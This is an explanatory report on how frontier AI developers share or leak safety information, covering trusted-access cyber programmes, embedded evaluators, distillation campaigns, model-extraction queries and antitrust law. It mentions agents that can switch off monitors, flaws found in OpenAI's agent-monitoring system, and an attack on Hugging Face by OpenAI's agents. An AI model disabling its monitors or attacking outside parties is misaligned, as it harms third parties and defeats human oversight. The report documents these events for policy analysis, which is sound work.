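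The exchange protected the models better than it protected the tests. A company that tests a rival's model has to send its questions to the rival's computers, where the rival could record them and train future models to pass. The developer being tested also has to trust a competitor with a less protected version of its model. Bowman and colleagues expected such exchanges to remain a small part of their safety testing, because the exchanges take a lot of organising and testers know their own models best. They thought publishing the tests would reach more developers. OpenAI found the tests straightforward to run but wanted more standard tools for the next round.

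### Access for vetted defenders

Trusted access programmes give selected users conditional access to a powerful model. Users learn what the model can find, such as flaws in their own software, but not how the developer built the model. In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing to give selected organisations access to Mythos Preview instead of releasing it to the public. The 11 launch partners included Apple, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

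By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic then extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, choosing those whose software could cause a catastrophe if attacked. The new users included NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

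The launch partners included three competitors (Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business) but not OpenAI, Meta or xAI. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, said he would welcome OpenAI "in principle". According to DigitalToday, he also said partners could use the model only for security work, not for research or product development, while Anthropic could use it for anything. He acknowledged the imbalance but called it standard practice.

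Anthropic can enforce limits on the use of its model more easily than on the use of an idea, because it can see what people ask the model to do. For its latest model in this class, Anthropic keeps users' data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Partners therefore give up some information too. A competitor that scans its own code with the model could reveal unfixed flaws to Anthropic.

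In October Anthropic replaced the single group with three tiers, described in its *Cyber Verification Program*. Individual researchers can apply for the lowest tier, which covers defensive work. The middle tier is for organisations that carry out authorised attacks to test security, and allows each up to 75 users. Glasswing's members moved to the highest tier, which covers testing systems such as power grids and allows each organisation up to 25 users. Anthropic and the US government jointly review new applications for that tier, so a foreign competitor seeking access would have to satisfy both.

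OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two tiers. Blue makes several of OpenAI's general models less likely to refuse defensive work, and individuals can apply. Red also gives approved organisations specialised hacking models, although the newest, GPT-6 Cyber, needs separate approval. OpenAI forbids users to resell their access or pass it to customers. A separate programme lets partners build the models into security products. The partners featured in OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network* are security companies such as Cloudflare and Sophos, and none is a frontier developer. Three of them, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, were also Glasswing launch partners, so they can compare the two developers' models, which the developers themselves may not be able to do.

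Critics objected to a company choosing whom to protect. Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* (2026) argued that 50 organisations couldn't replace the expertise of all security researchers. The model would probably be weakest on unusual software, such as the code in medical devices, but an attacker who knew the field could still use it very effectively there. The essay called for more data and wider access for specialists. Anthropic had published the model's successes but not how often it reported flaws that didn't exist, so outsiders couldn't judge whether the restriction was justified. The lowest tier was later opened to individuals, which partly answered the complaint about access.

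When OpenAI announced its own security programme, it promised to avoid "arbitrarily deciding who gets access for legitimate use and who doesn't". Free Systems' *Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?* read this as a criticism of Glasswing, and argued that without OpenAI the project would look like a club led by Anthropic. But OpenAI also decides whom to approve. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) pointed out that selective access lets both companies earn money from dangerous abilities while keeping those abilities away from criminals.

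Most European organisations had to wait for access to Mythos at first. CEPA's *Europe Should Blame Itself for Its Mythos Exclusion* suggested that this was because a closed preview might keep the model outside the EU's AI Act, which carries heavy fines, and because Washington no longer fully trusted its allies. Neither reason has much to do with how well European defenders would have used the model.

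### Evaluators who see inside several companies

An outside evaluator can examine evidence that a developer won't show its rivals and publish only the conclusions. In September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged to give such evaluators access similar to that of an Anthropic employee, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why an evaluator would want this access. Testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development.

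In October, Anthropic began giving this access to a team from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. The evidence behind them may include details that would help attackers, or commercial secrets about training and computing power, so readers will have to trust METR's judgement about evidence they can't see.

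OpenAI had tried a more restricted arrangement from July 21 to August 11. The non-profits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine its system for monitoring AI agents. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, who worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages of findings, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The evaluators couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had removed.

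On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators, including METR. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the terms gave them less than the employee-level access Altman had promised.

METR now works with both companies, which makes it useful to them but also means it could leak information between them. An evaluator might learn at one developer that agents can switch off a certain kind of monitor, then find the same monitor at another. If it warns the second developer, it may break its agreement with the first. Even if it says nothing, the second developer may guess why it is testing that monitor before anything else. The evaluator could ask both developers in advance for permission to pass on a bare warning, the least detailed of the four levels, and leave each to investigate its own system.

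One measure under discussion in October would bar evaluators from working at two developers at once. That would reduce this risk, but it would also prevent anyone from noticing that two developers had the same problem.

Financial ties between developers and evaluators are a further difficulty. Anthropic pays the consulting company Accenture, which it named as its first embedded evaluator even though the two already ran a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators had published an open letter against such ties. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that evaluators without such ties still have little bargaining power, because no uniform rules set out what a developer has to show them.

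Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If he is right, evaluators with full access to OpenAI's documents could still miss problems that nobody has written down.

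## How does knowledge leak between AI developers?

Companies lose secrets even when they try to keep them. The economist Edwin Mansfield surveyed 100 American firms and reported in 1985 that rivals learned of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months, on average. They generally learned the details of how a new product or process worked within about a year.

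Rivals take longer to build on an idea than to learn of it. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* used citations to measure how quickly American companies took up one another's work. The typical delay was 3.3 years for scientific findings and 4.8 years for technology. A citation shows that somebody used an idea, which usually happens well after the first competitor hears of it.

All these periods are long compared with the time between AI model releases. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. If details of K2 had taken a year to leak, the model would already have been two releases old.

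### Employees who change jobs

According to xAI, eight of its engineers and executives left for OpenAI in the summer of 2025. The company alleged that two of them, Xuechen Li and Jimmy Fraiture, took source code and other confidential material around the time they accepted OpenAI's offers. xAI sued Li, and a judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI. In September, xAI also sued OpenAI.

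xAI's case against OpenAI failed twice. Judge Rita Lin dismissed it in February 2026 because xAI had described its former employees' conduct but not OpenAI's. As Mondaq's *XAI V. OpenAI* explains, courts in many places accept the argument that someone in a similar new job will inevitably use the old employer's secrets. California's courts reject it because it would let companies stop people from working for competitors, so a company suing there has to show that the competitor acquired, disclosed or used a secret.

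xAI tried again with a narrower complaint about Li. Lin dismissed that one on June 15, and Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that she did not allow another attempt. She held that asking a new employee to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

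The rulings show how much knowledge can move between companies without legal consequences. An engineer who remembers that a training method failed at her last company can save her new one months of work without copying a file, and she may not notice that she is using a secret. The rulings don't show whether OpenAI learned anything useful, because they concern what xAI could allege.

### Theft for a foreign competitor

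Courts have punished the copying of files, though less severely than prosecutors hoped. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, moved more than 500 confidential files to his personal cloud account over roughly a year, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. The files described the hardware and software of the data centres where Google trains large models. Several months after he began copying them, a young Chinese company offered him a job as chief technology officer. In 2023 he founded his own company in China and told potential backers that it could replicate and improve on Google's system. Prosecutors said that while he was in China promoting the company, an intern used his identification card so that he would appear to be at the office.

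In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended at the time of the thefts that he would benefit the Chinese government. He called the thefts "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The trade secret convictions stood, and on September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison minus one day and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026), *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*.

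If the thefts were as feeble as the judge thought, it is worrying that they continued for about a year at a company with Google's resources. The verdict is little evidence of how much the files were worth to a competitor. Instructions for running thousands of chips together are of limited use to a company that can't buy the chips.

### Mistakes

Developers also publish things by accident. In March 2026 Anthropic released a version of Claude Code, its programming tool, with a debugging file that let anyone reconstruct the tool's roughly half a million lines of source code. Anthropic blamed human error and used copyright notices to get copies removed from the code-sharing site GitHub, but many people had already downloaded the code. Competitors could see how Anthropic gave its model instructions and tools, but the leak did not include the model's weights.

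In the best-known leak of weights, Meta gave approved researchers access to LLaMA in February 2023, and about a week later somebody posted the weights on a public forum. As in the earlier example of telling ten companies about a flaw, the risk grew with every recipient. If each of 1,000 recipients had a 0.5% chance of leaking the weights, the chance that at least one would do so would be over 99%.

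### What a product gives away

A company that sells access to a model has to let customers, including any competitors among them, see what the model does. Competitors can sometimes use this access to work out part of the model's design. In 2024, researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities recovered the final layer of two older OpenAI models with less than $20 worth of queries.

The researchers' method relied on how a language model chooses its next word. The model first summarises the text so far as a list of h numbers, then multiplies this list by a fixed table to get a score for every word in its vocabulary. OpenAI kept h secret, but it can be worked out from the scores. If h is 2, for example, every list of scores is a mixture of the same two patterns, even if the vocabulary has 50,000 words, so a third list will be a combination of the first two. The researchers collected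 thousands of lists from real models and counted how many were independent of one another, which showed that h was 1,024 for one model and 2,048 for another. They warned OpenAI, which restricted the features that had made the attack possible, and nobody sued.

A rival can also learn just from seeing that something works. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI hid the model's raw reasoning and did not publish the training method. Four months later, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well on many tests, and explained how it had trained the model. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, said that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. But OpenAI began complaining privately about distillation soon after R1 appeared, according to Taipei Times (2026). Both accounts may be right,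 because a company can work out a method for itself and still use a rival's answers to speed up training.

### What a student model learns

In distillation, a student model learns from the outputs of a teacher model. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones.

Training adjusts the student model to make each next word of the teacher's answer more likely. If the student gave a word the probability p, its penalty is −log p, so raising the probability from 25% to 50% cuts the penalty from 1.39 to 0.69. Training repeats this over millions of words.

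A developer that distils its own model can train the student on the probabilities behind the teacher's answers as well as the answers themselves. If the teacher estimates a 60% chance that a patient has flu, a 30% chance of a cold and a 10% chance of something else, the developer can use all three figures, whereas a rival usually sees only the answer "flu". The rival therefore needs many more answers to learn the same thing.

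A student model picks up style much more easily than knowledge. In 2023 researchers at the University of California, Berkeley trained small models on ChatGPT's answers. The models learned to sound confident and well organised, and people often rated their answers as highly as ChatGPT's. But tests of factual accuracy and problem solving showed little improvement except on tasks that the training data covered well.

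Models learn more from worked reasoning. When DeepSeek released R1, it also trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them step-by-step solutions from R1. One of these models, with 32 billion parameters, solved 72.6% of the problems from a difficult American mathematics competition. DeepSeek had also trained the same starting model by trial and error without R1's solutions, and that version solved 47%. The smaller model already had most of the mathematical knowledge it needed, and it learned how to use that knowledge from R1's solutions.

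This is why developers hide their models' raw reasoning, and why distillers try to recover it. But the reasoning also helps outside safety researchers understand why a model misbehaved, so hiding it from competitors makes their work harder.

The teacher can grade the student's attempts instead of writing answers, like the reward model in RLHF. The student can then train on problems that the teacher never solved.

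Distillation doesn't give the student the teacher's weights, its training data or the method that produced it, so a rival that copies one model still has to work out how to build the next. It also can't replace the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. The largest distillation campaign that Anthropic reported in February 2026 involved about 13 million exchanges. If each one contained 5,000 tokens, or word fragments, the total would be 65 billion. DeepSeek used more than 200 times as many, 14.8 trillion, in the first stage of training for V3, the model on which it based R1.

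Copied models can also lack the teacher's safeguards, as Meserole told Congress. A student model learns to refuse only if its training data includes refusals, and a distiller interested in programming has no reason to ask the teacher for help with weapons. The student also learns nothing about weapons directly from the programming answers, so the main danger is that it gains general skills, such as writing code, that people can put to harmful uses.

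### How developers detect distillation

A single distillation request can look ordinary. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt asking the model to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning completely. Anthropic becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts, all targeting the same narrow skill.

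Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so distillers there buy access from resellers, who spread the requests across large networks of accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of other customers. When Anthropic closed an account, a new one replaced it.

Anthropic attributed over 16 million exchanges to about 24,000 accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so counting requests per account is not enough. Anthropic had to connect the accounts through shared payment methods, identical timing, network addresses and similar prompts. It also looks for requests designed to draw out a model's reasoning.

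Honest customers can produce the same pattern. A university testing a model for bias might send thousands of nearly identical questions and ask for the reasoning each time. Anthropic has tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups because distillers used those accounts most often. Some independent researchers who look for flaws will now have to prove their identity too.

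### The claims of February 2026

On February 12, OpenAI sent a memo about DeepSeek to a committee of the US House of Representatives. According to Just Security and The News, OpenAI said that people at DeepSeek had written code to collect outputs from American models automatically, and that users of accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had hidden where their requests came from. The published extracts don't include the number of accounts or queries.

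Anthropic was more specific when it accused three Chinese developers on February 23.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets | Evidence Anthropic cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, and answers to political questions that would pass censorship | Request data traced to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, use of tools, programming and computer vision | Request data that matched senior employees' public profiles |
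| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming and use of tools | Request data, infrastructure, and timing that matched its product plans |

MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the total. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before the company released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours.

The totals don't show how much each company gained. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are less than a fifth of the 800,000 examples it had used to train its own small models. They could still have been valuable, because DeepSeek used some of them to have Claude grade answers, and a good grader can improve a model with relatively little text. MiniMax's total is large enough to have helped it considerably if most of the answers were usable.

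Anthropic said it had high confidence in its attributions, partly because other companies had seen the same actors. It published descriptions and totals but not the underlying records, so outsiders have to take the attributions on trust. Anthropic also has an interest in how people interpret them, because it supports export controls on advanced chips. It argued in the same post that the Chinese companies' progress depended significantly on American models and therefore did not show that the controls had failed. Fortune (2026) noted that it is difficult to say where standard industry practice begins.

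After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop it. *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026) reports that some experts doubted Fable could have been the main source of K3's abilities, because the two releases were so close together. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 37 days before Moonshot presented K3 on July 16, and Fable was offline for about half of that time because of the export order. Moonshot could have used Fable's answers for finishing touches, but it had little time for more. It could have used answers from earlier Claude models for longer.

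Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that K3's gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. China's Ministry of Commerce also denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation was common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers outside both governments pointed to the lack of published evidence and to K3's technical innovations.

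There is some publicly checkable evidence on the other side. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research analysed K3's answers and found that it identified itself as Claude in a significant share of them, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. Moonshot probably trained K3 on text that Claude had written. Some of that text could have come from public web pages where people post their conversations with Claude, and K3's answers don't show how much of its skill came from Claude's text.

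The strongest evidence that distillation helps Chinese developers is a November report that defences against it slowed two of them. By September, Anthropic had linked nearly 200 million exchanges to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI. Anthropic and OpenAI had both improved their defences. The Business Times then reported, citing an anonymous source, that these defences had slowed Moonshot and were part of the reason Z.AI missed the planned November release of its next flagship, GLM-5.5.

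New American limits on renting advanced chips abroad took effect that same month and could cause further delays. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that blocking distillation mainly slows the refinement of existing models in the near term, while limits on computing power affect the large training runs behind new flagships. That fits the student-model results, in which outputs improved an already trained model. Distillation probably saves a rival some months, but the sources don't give a more precise figure.

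American developers now share signs of such campaigns through the Frontier Model Forum, and the dispute has prompted bills in Congress.

### How long a secret lasts

The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. The UK's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI*. The institute compared the models on cybersecurity tasks, so its figures may not apply to other abilities.

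These gaps would exist even if nothing leaked, so they don't show how long a secret lasts. Developers of open models hire skilled researchers, read the same published papers and try many of the same ideas, so they can rediscover methods on their own. Suppose an open developer matches a closed one after four months. Leakage saved it six months if it would otherwise have needed ten, but only one month if it would have needed five. To separate leakage from rediscovery, we would need to know how fast the open developer would have progressed without leaks, and the delays reported in November are about the closest public evidence of that.

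The gap can also be a poor measure of how long a secret lasts. Epoch AI and the institute can test only models they have access to, and a closed developer may have used its model internally for months before releasing it, so rivals may have taken longer to catch up than the measured gap. An open model may also score well on popular tests but do worse on unfamiliar work. Even a rival that matches a model's performance may have used a different method, so the original method can stay secret long after it has stopped giving its owner an advantage.

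How long a secret lasts depends on the kind of knowledge. When a company demonstrates an ability, everyone immediately learns that it is possible. Good security can protect model weights for as long as the company keeps them off other people's machines. Training methods fall in between, because employees remember them and competitors look for them independently.

The value of withholding something dangerous depends on what the developer does before others catch up. Suppose its new model finds 10,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and the software makers can fix 1,500 a month once they know about them. If rivals' models take four months to find the same flaws, the makers will have fixed 6,000 by then. If rivals take seven months, the makers will have fixed them all. But if the developer tells nobody, all 10,000 flaws will still be there when rivals find them. Limited access such as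 Project Glasswing therefore makes sense if the software makers work quickly and the partners include the people whose software is most exposed.

A delay before competitors learn a training method that makes models more capable could give its developer time to study new dangers and test its safeguards. If the developer spends that time training an even stronger model instead, the public will be no better prepared when competitors catch up.

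## Does competition law prevent developers from sharing?

American competition (antitrust) law does not forbid developers from warning one another about dangerous flaws, but it makes some conversations between competitors legally risky. Uncertainty about the law has already limited what developers tell one another about distillation.

The main rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans any contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". It applies only to agreements, so a developer that decides on its own to delay a model or keep a finding secret does not violate it.

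Courts judge agreements between competitors by one of two standards, as Felstead (2025) explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. Agreements to fix prices, divide up a market or limit output are usually illegal per se, meaning the court condemns them without examining their effects. Most other agreements fall under the rule of reason, which requires the plaintiff to show that the agreement harms competition, for example by raising prices or slowing innovation. The companies can respond that it also helps competition, perhaps by producing a better product, and the court weighs the harms against the benefits.

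Courts may give safety benefits little weight in this analysis. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned competitive bidding and argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. One contributor to an expert panel in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thought the decision arguably stops courts from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition. A developer therefore has a stronger defense if it argues that an exchange improves its product than if it argues that competition is dangerous.

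The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all sue. Private plaintiffs bring most antitrust cases, and those who win can normally collect three times their losses. If five million subscribers each prove a loss of $10, their losses total $50 million and the company pays $150 million. In the earlier worked decision, warning a rival left the developer $3 million better off. A 2% chance of losing such a case would wipe out that gain, even before legal fees.

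### A jailbreak, a test result and a release date

Suppose developer A finds a jailbreak that also works on developer B's model and sends it to B, which fixes its model. Each company still sets its own prices and decides what to build, and their customers get a safer product, so a plaintiff would have trouble showing any harm to competition. The exchange would become legally riskier if the companies also agreed to switch off a popular feature until they had a fix, because they would then be limiting output together.

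Now suppose A tells B that its unreleased model finds software flaws far better than any model on the market. B can use the warning to test its own next model for the same ability, but it also learns how strong A's next product will be. B might speed up its work, or it might decide it can't catch up and spend less on research, which would reduce competition. Felstead notes that a company with access to a rival's non-public model may be able to infer market-sensitive information from it. A court would probably still apply the rule of reason, but the companies would have to explain why B needed the result. A could reduce the risk by sharing the test instead of the result, or by sending the result only to B's safety staff.

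Finally, suppose A tells B that it will release the model on March 1. The date helps B time its own release to avoid competing head-on, but it doesn't help B fix anything. Felstead gives projected release dates as an example of information that can weaken rivalry even without a formal agreement. Exchanging dates is not automatically illegal, but a plaintiff could use the exchange as evidence that the companies had secretly agreed on their timing, and a court might treat that agreement as a limit on output.

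The legal risk rises from the jailbreak to the release date because the information becomes less useful for defence and more useful for coordinating business decisions. A release date can sometimes help defence, though, because companies whose software has flaws may need to know when a model that can find those flaws will become widely available. A could tell those companies and the government without telling B.

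### Agreements to pause

Some safety proposals go further and require competitors to agree on a delay. In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that when one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, the others should pause work on similar models too. They described four versions, which Felstead analysed under Section 1.

If each developer pauses voluntarily, with no express or implied agreement, the developers face little legal risk. If they sign a contract to pause, a court could treat it as a limit on output and condemn it per se. In another version, each developer separately hires the same auditor and promises to pause whenever the auditor reports that anyone's model has failed. One company's failure would still stop another's work, but Felstead thinks an independent auditor with objective tests would give the companies a better argument for the rule of reason. If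 a law requires the pause, the companies don't violate antitrust law by obeying it.

A promise in OpenAI's charter could cause similar trouble. The charter says that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building human-level AI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. OpenAI could decide on its own to stop competing, but it would presumably need an agreement with the other company to assist it.

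A lawsuit now tests what conduct counts as an agreement. On September 18, 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a proposed nationwide class action in California federal court. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, they allege that the companies agreed to slow AI development, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. Their main evidence is that Dario Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown on September 12, and that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with him the same day. The plaintiffs argue that the law doesn't allow "competitors to decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". This argument is close to the Supreme Court's reasoning about the engineers.

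*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself. They trace the alleged coordination to a July statement about competitive pressure not to slow down alone, signed by senior employees of several developers.

The plaintiffs may struggle to prove an agreement. Executives can endorse the same idea in public without promising one another anything, and the Supreme Court held in 2007 that parallel behaviour by competitors is not enough. In the same essay, Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver covering "certain kinds of safety conversations". The request suggests the companies had not yet settled on a plan, though it also shows he knew such talks were legally risky. OpenAI paused some training during the summer, but Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes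 the pause as a response to an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which gave OpenAI a reason to pause independent of any agreement.

SpaceXAI tried to separate its part of the case and take it to arbitration. *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026) reported that the plaintiffs opposed this on October 27. *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026), published on November 16, reported that the judge refused to let the company separate its part of the case. That ruling was procedural and did not decide whether the companies had agreed to anything.

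### Protection under existing law

The closest precedent for sharing information about AI threats comes from computer security. In April 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC found that some companies hesitated to tell competitors about cyberattacks because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust law. The agencies said in a joint statement that antitrust law should not be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". The statement covered technical information, such as signs of an attack and methods of defence, which differs from information about prices, output or strategy. By the same reasoning, a developer could safely share a jailbreak or the network address of a malicious account.

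The agencies' statement did not bind private plaintiffs, so Congress went further 20 months later with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The Act allows private companies to exchange cyber threat indicators or defensive measures, or help one another deal with a cybersecurity threat, without violating antitrust law, as long as they do so for cybersecurity purposes. A report about accounts trying to steal model weights would probably qualify, but a finding that a model can help design a pathogen probably would not, because it doesn't concern a threat to an information system.

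The 2015 Act is also temporary. It lapsed in September 2025, but in July 2026 the sponsors of a new AI bill described cyber threat-sharing as legal under current law, which implies that Congress had revived it. Before relying on the exemption, a developer has to check that it is still in force.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 requires courts to judge qualifying joint research ventures under the rule of reason, even if their conduct would otherwise be illegal per se. Companies that notify the Justice Department and the FTC of the venture can also limit any damages to the plaintiffs' actual losses. In the example above, this limit would cut the judgment from $150 million to $50 million and the expected cost from $3 million to $1 million, so warning the rival would be worthwhile again.

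Felstead thinks the 1993 Act would probably cover two developers that design safety tests together or exchange technical benchmarks. It would not cover an agreement to pause, because the Act excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or distribution of a participant's products. It also excludes exchanges of marketing information that the research doesn't reasonably require, and a release date could well be such information. The protection against per se treatment applies to companies making or carrying out a contract, and an engineer who wants to call a colleague at another company about a newly found jailbreak usually has no contract to rely on.

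A developer can also ask the Justice Department how it would respond to a proposed plan, a process called a business review. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* objects that both often take months, too slow for an urgent flaw. The delay is a good reason not to seek a review before sharing each jailbreak, but companies could ask once about the rules of a permanent exchange and then use it for years.

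Until December 2024, companies could also consult general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which the two agencies had issued in 2000. The guidelines included "safety zones" for collaborations that the agencies presumed lawful. One zone covered companies with a combined market share of 20% or less, and another covered research when at least three other independent efforts could substitute for it. The largest AI developers might not have qualified for either. The agencies withdrew the guidelines because they considered them outdated. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chair, dissented. By July 2026 the agencies were working on a replacement, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

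### European law

The main European rule, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, covers looser coordination as well as agreements. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports that a senior EU competition official, discussing pricing algorithms, stressed that enforcers need not prove a formal agreement. An exchange of information can be enough. Two developers that tell each other their release dates might therefore face more legal risk in the EU than in the US.

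EU law also recognises the benefits of joint research. A 2023 European Commission regulation, quoted by Felstead, states that cooperation is most likely to promote progress when the partners contribute complementary skills or assets. Two developers that test each other's models could argue that their skills are complementary, because each has found weaknesses that the other missed. But an American exemption would not bind European enforcers, so a developer that sells in both the US and the EU would still have to consider both sets of rules.

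### The July 2026 bill

On July 23, 2026, two Republicans and two Democrats introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act (S. 5105 in the Senate and H.R. 9914 in the House). It would extend the approach of the 2015 Act to AI and add protection for coordinated delays.

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* covers six risks. One is that China, Russia, North Korea or Iran could steal, distil or weaponise AI in a way that significantly threatens national security. The others are substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee or shut down an AI system; AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of these dangers; and weak protection against unauthorised access that could lead to one of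 them or benefit one of the four countries. The Act would cover a jailbreak that produces instructions for a nerve agent, but not one that only produces insults.

Companies could exchange information about these risks, or lend each other software, data and staff, if they acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk. The definition of that phrase allows other motives if they make up no more than an "insubstantial part" of the action. This could be a problem for exchanges about distillation, which the sponsors most want to protect, because blocking distillation also protects the developers' sales. A court would have to decide whether the commercial benefit was a purpose of the exchange or only a result of it.

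Under the bill, a company that receives information would have to use it for security and set up reasonable internal controls to limit other uses. The Frontier Model Forum already restricts how its members use shared findings, and the bill would give them another reason to follow those restrictions, because a recipient that broke them could lose its exemption.

Competitors could also agree to delay or limit the release, development or testing of AI if their sole purpose was to reduce a covered risk. They would first have to send the Justice Department a written notice describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. The bill does not require them to wait for approval, and the department would have to keep the notice from the public. Customers might therefore not know that a new version of a product was late because its maker had agreed with a competitor to delay it.

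In an ordinary antitrust case, the plaintiff has to prove that the defendants broke the law. Under the bill, a company claiming the exemption would have to show that it probably acted in good faith and only for the purpose the bill allows. The exemption is a defence, so it would not stop anyone from suing. A developer might still spend a long time in court and have to hand over internal messages about its motives.

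The bill's clause on sharing information would not permit price-fixing, dividing a market, monopolisation, boycotts, or exchanges of price or cost information. This list does not apply to the clause on coordinated delay. A price-fixing scheme disguised as a delay would still fail the exclusive-purpose test, but the dispute would be about the companies' motives rather than a flat ban. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a one-page summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office, instead lists most of these practices as illegal in general. The summary also states that companies must notify the department before any coordinated action, whereas the bill requires notice only for a delay or limitation.

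If several developers agree to refuse service to a reseller that supplies distillers, a court might also find that they violated the ban on boycotts. They would be safer sharing the evidence and each making its own decision, or using the clause on coordinated limits and notifying the department.

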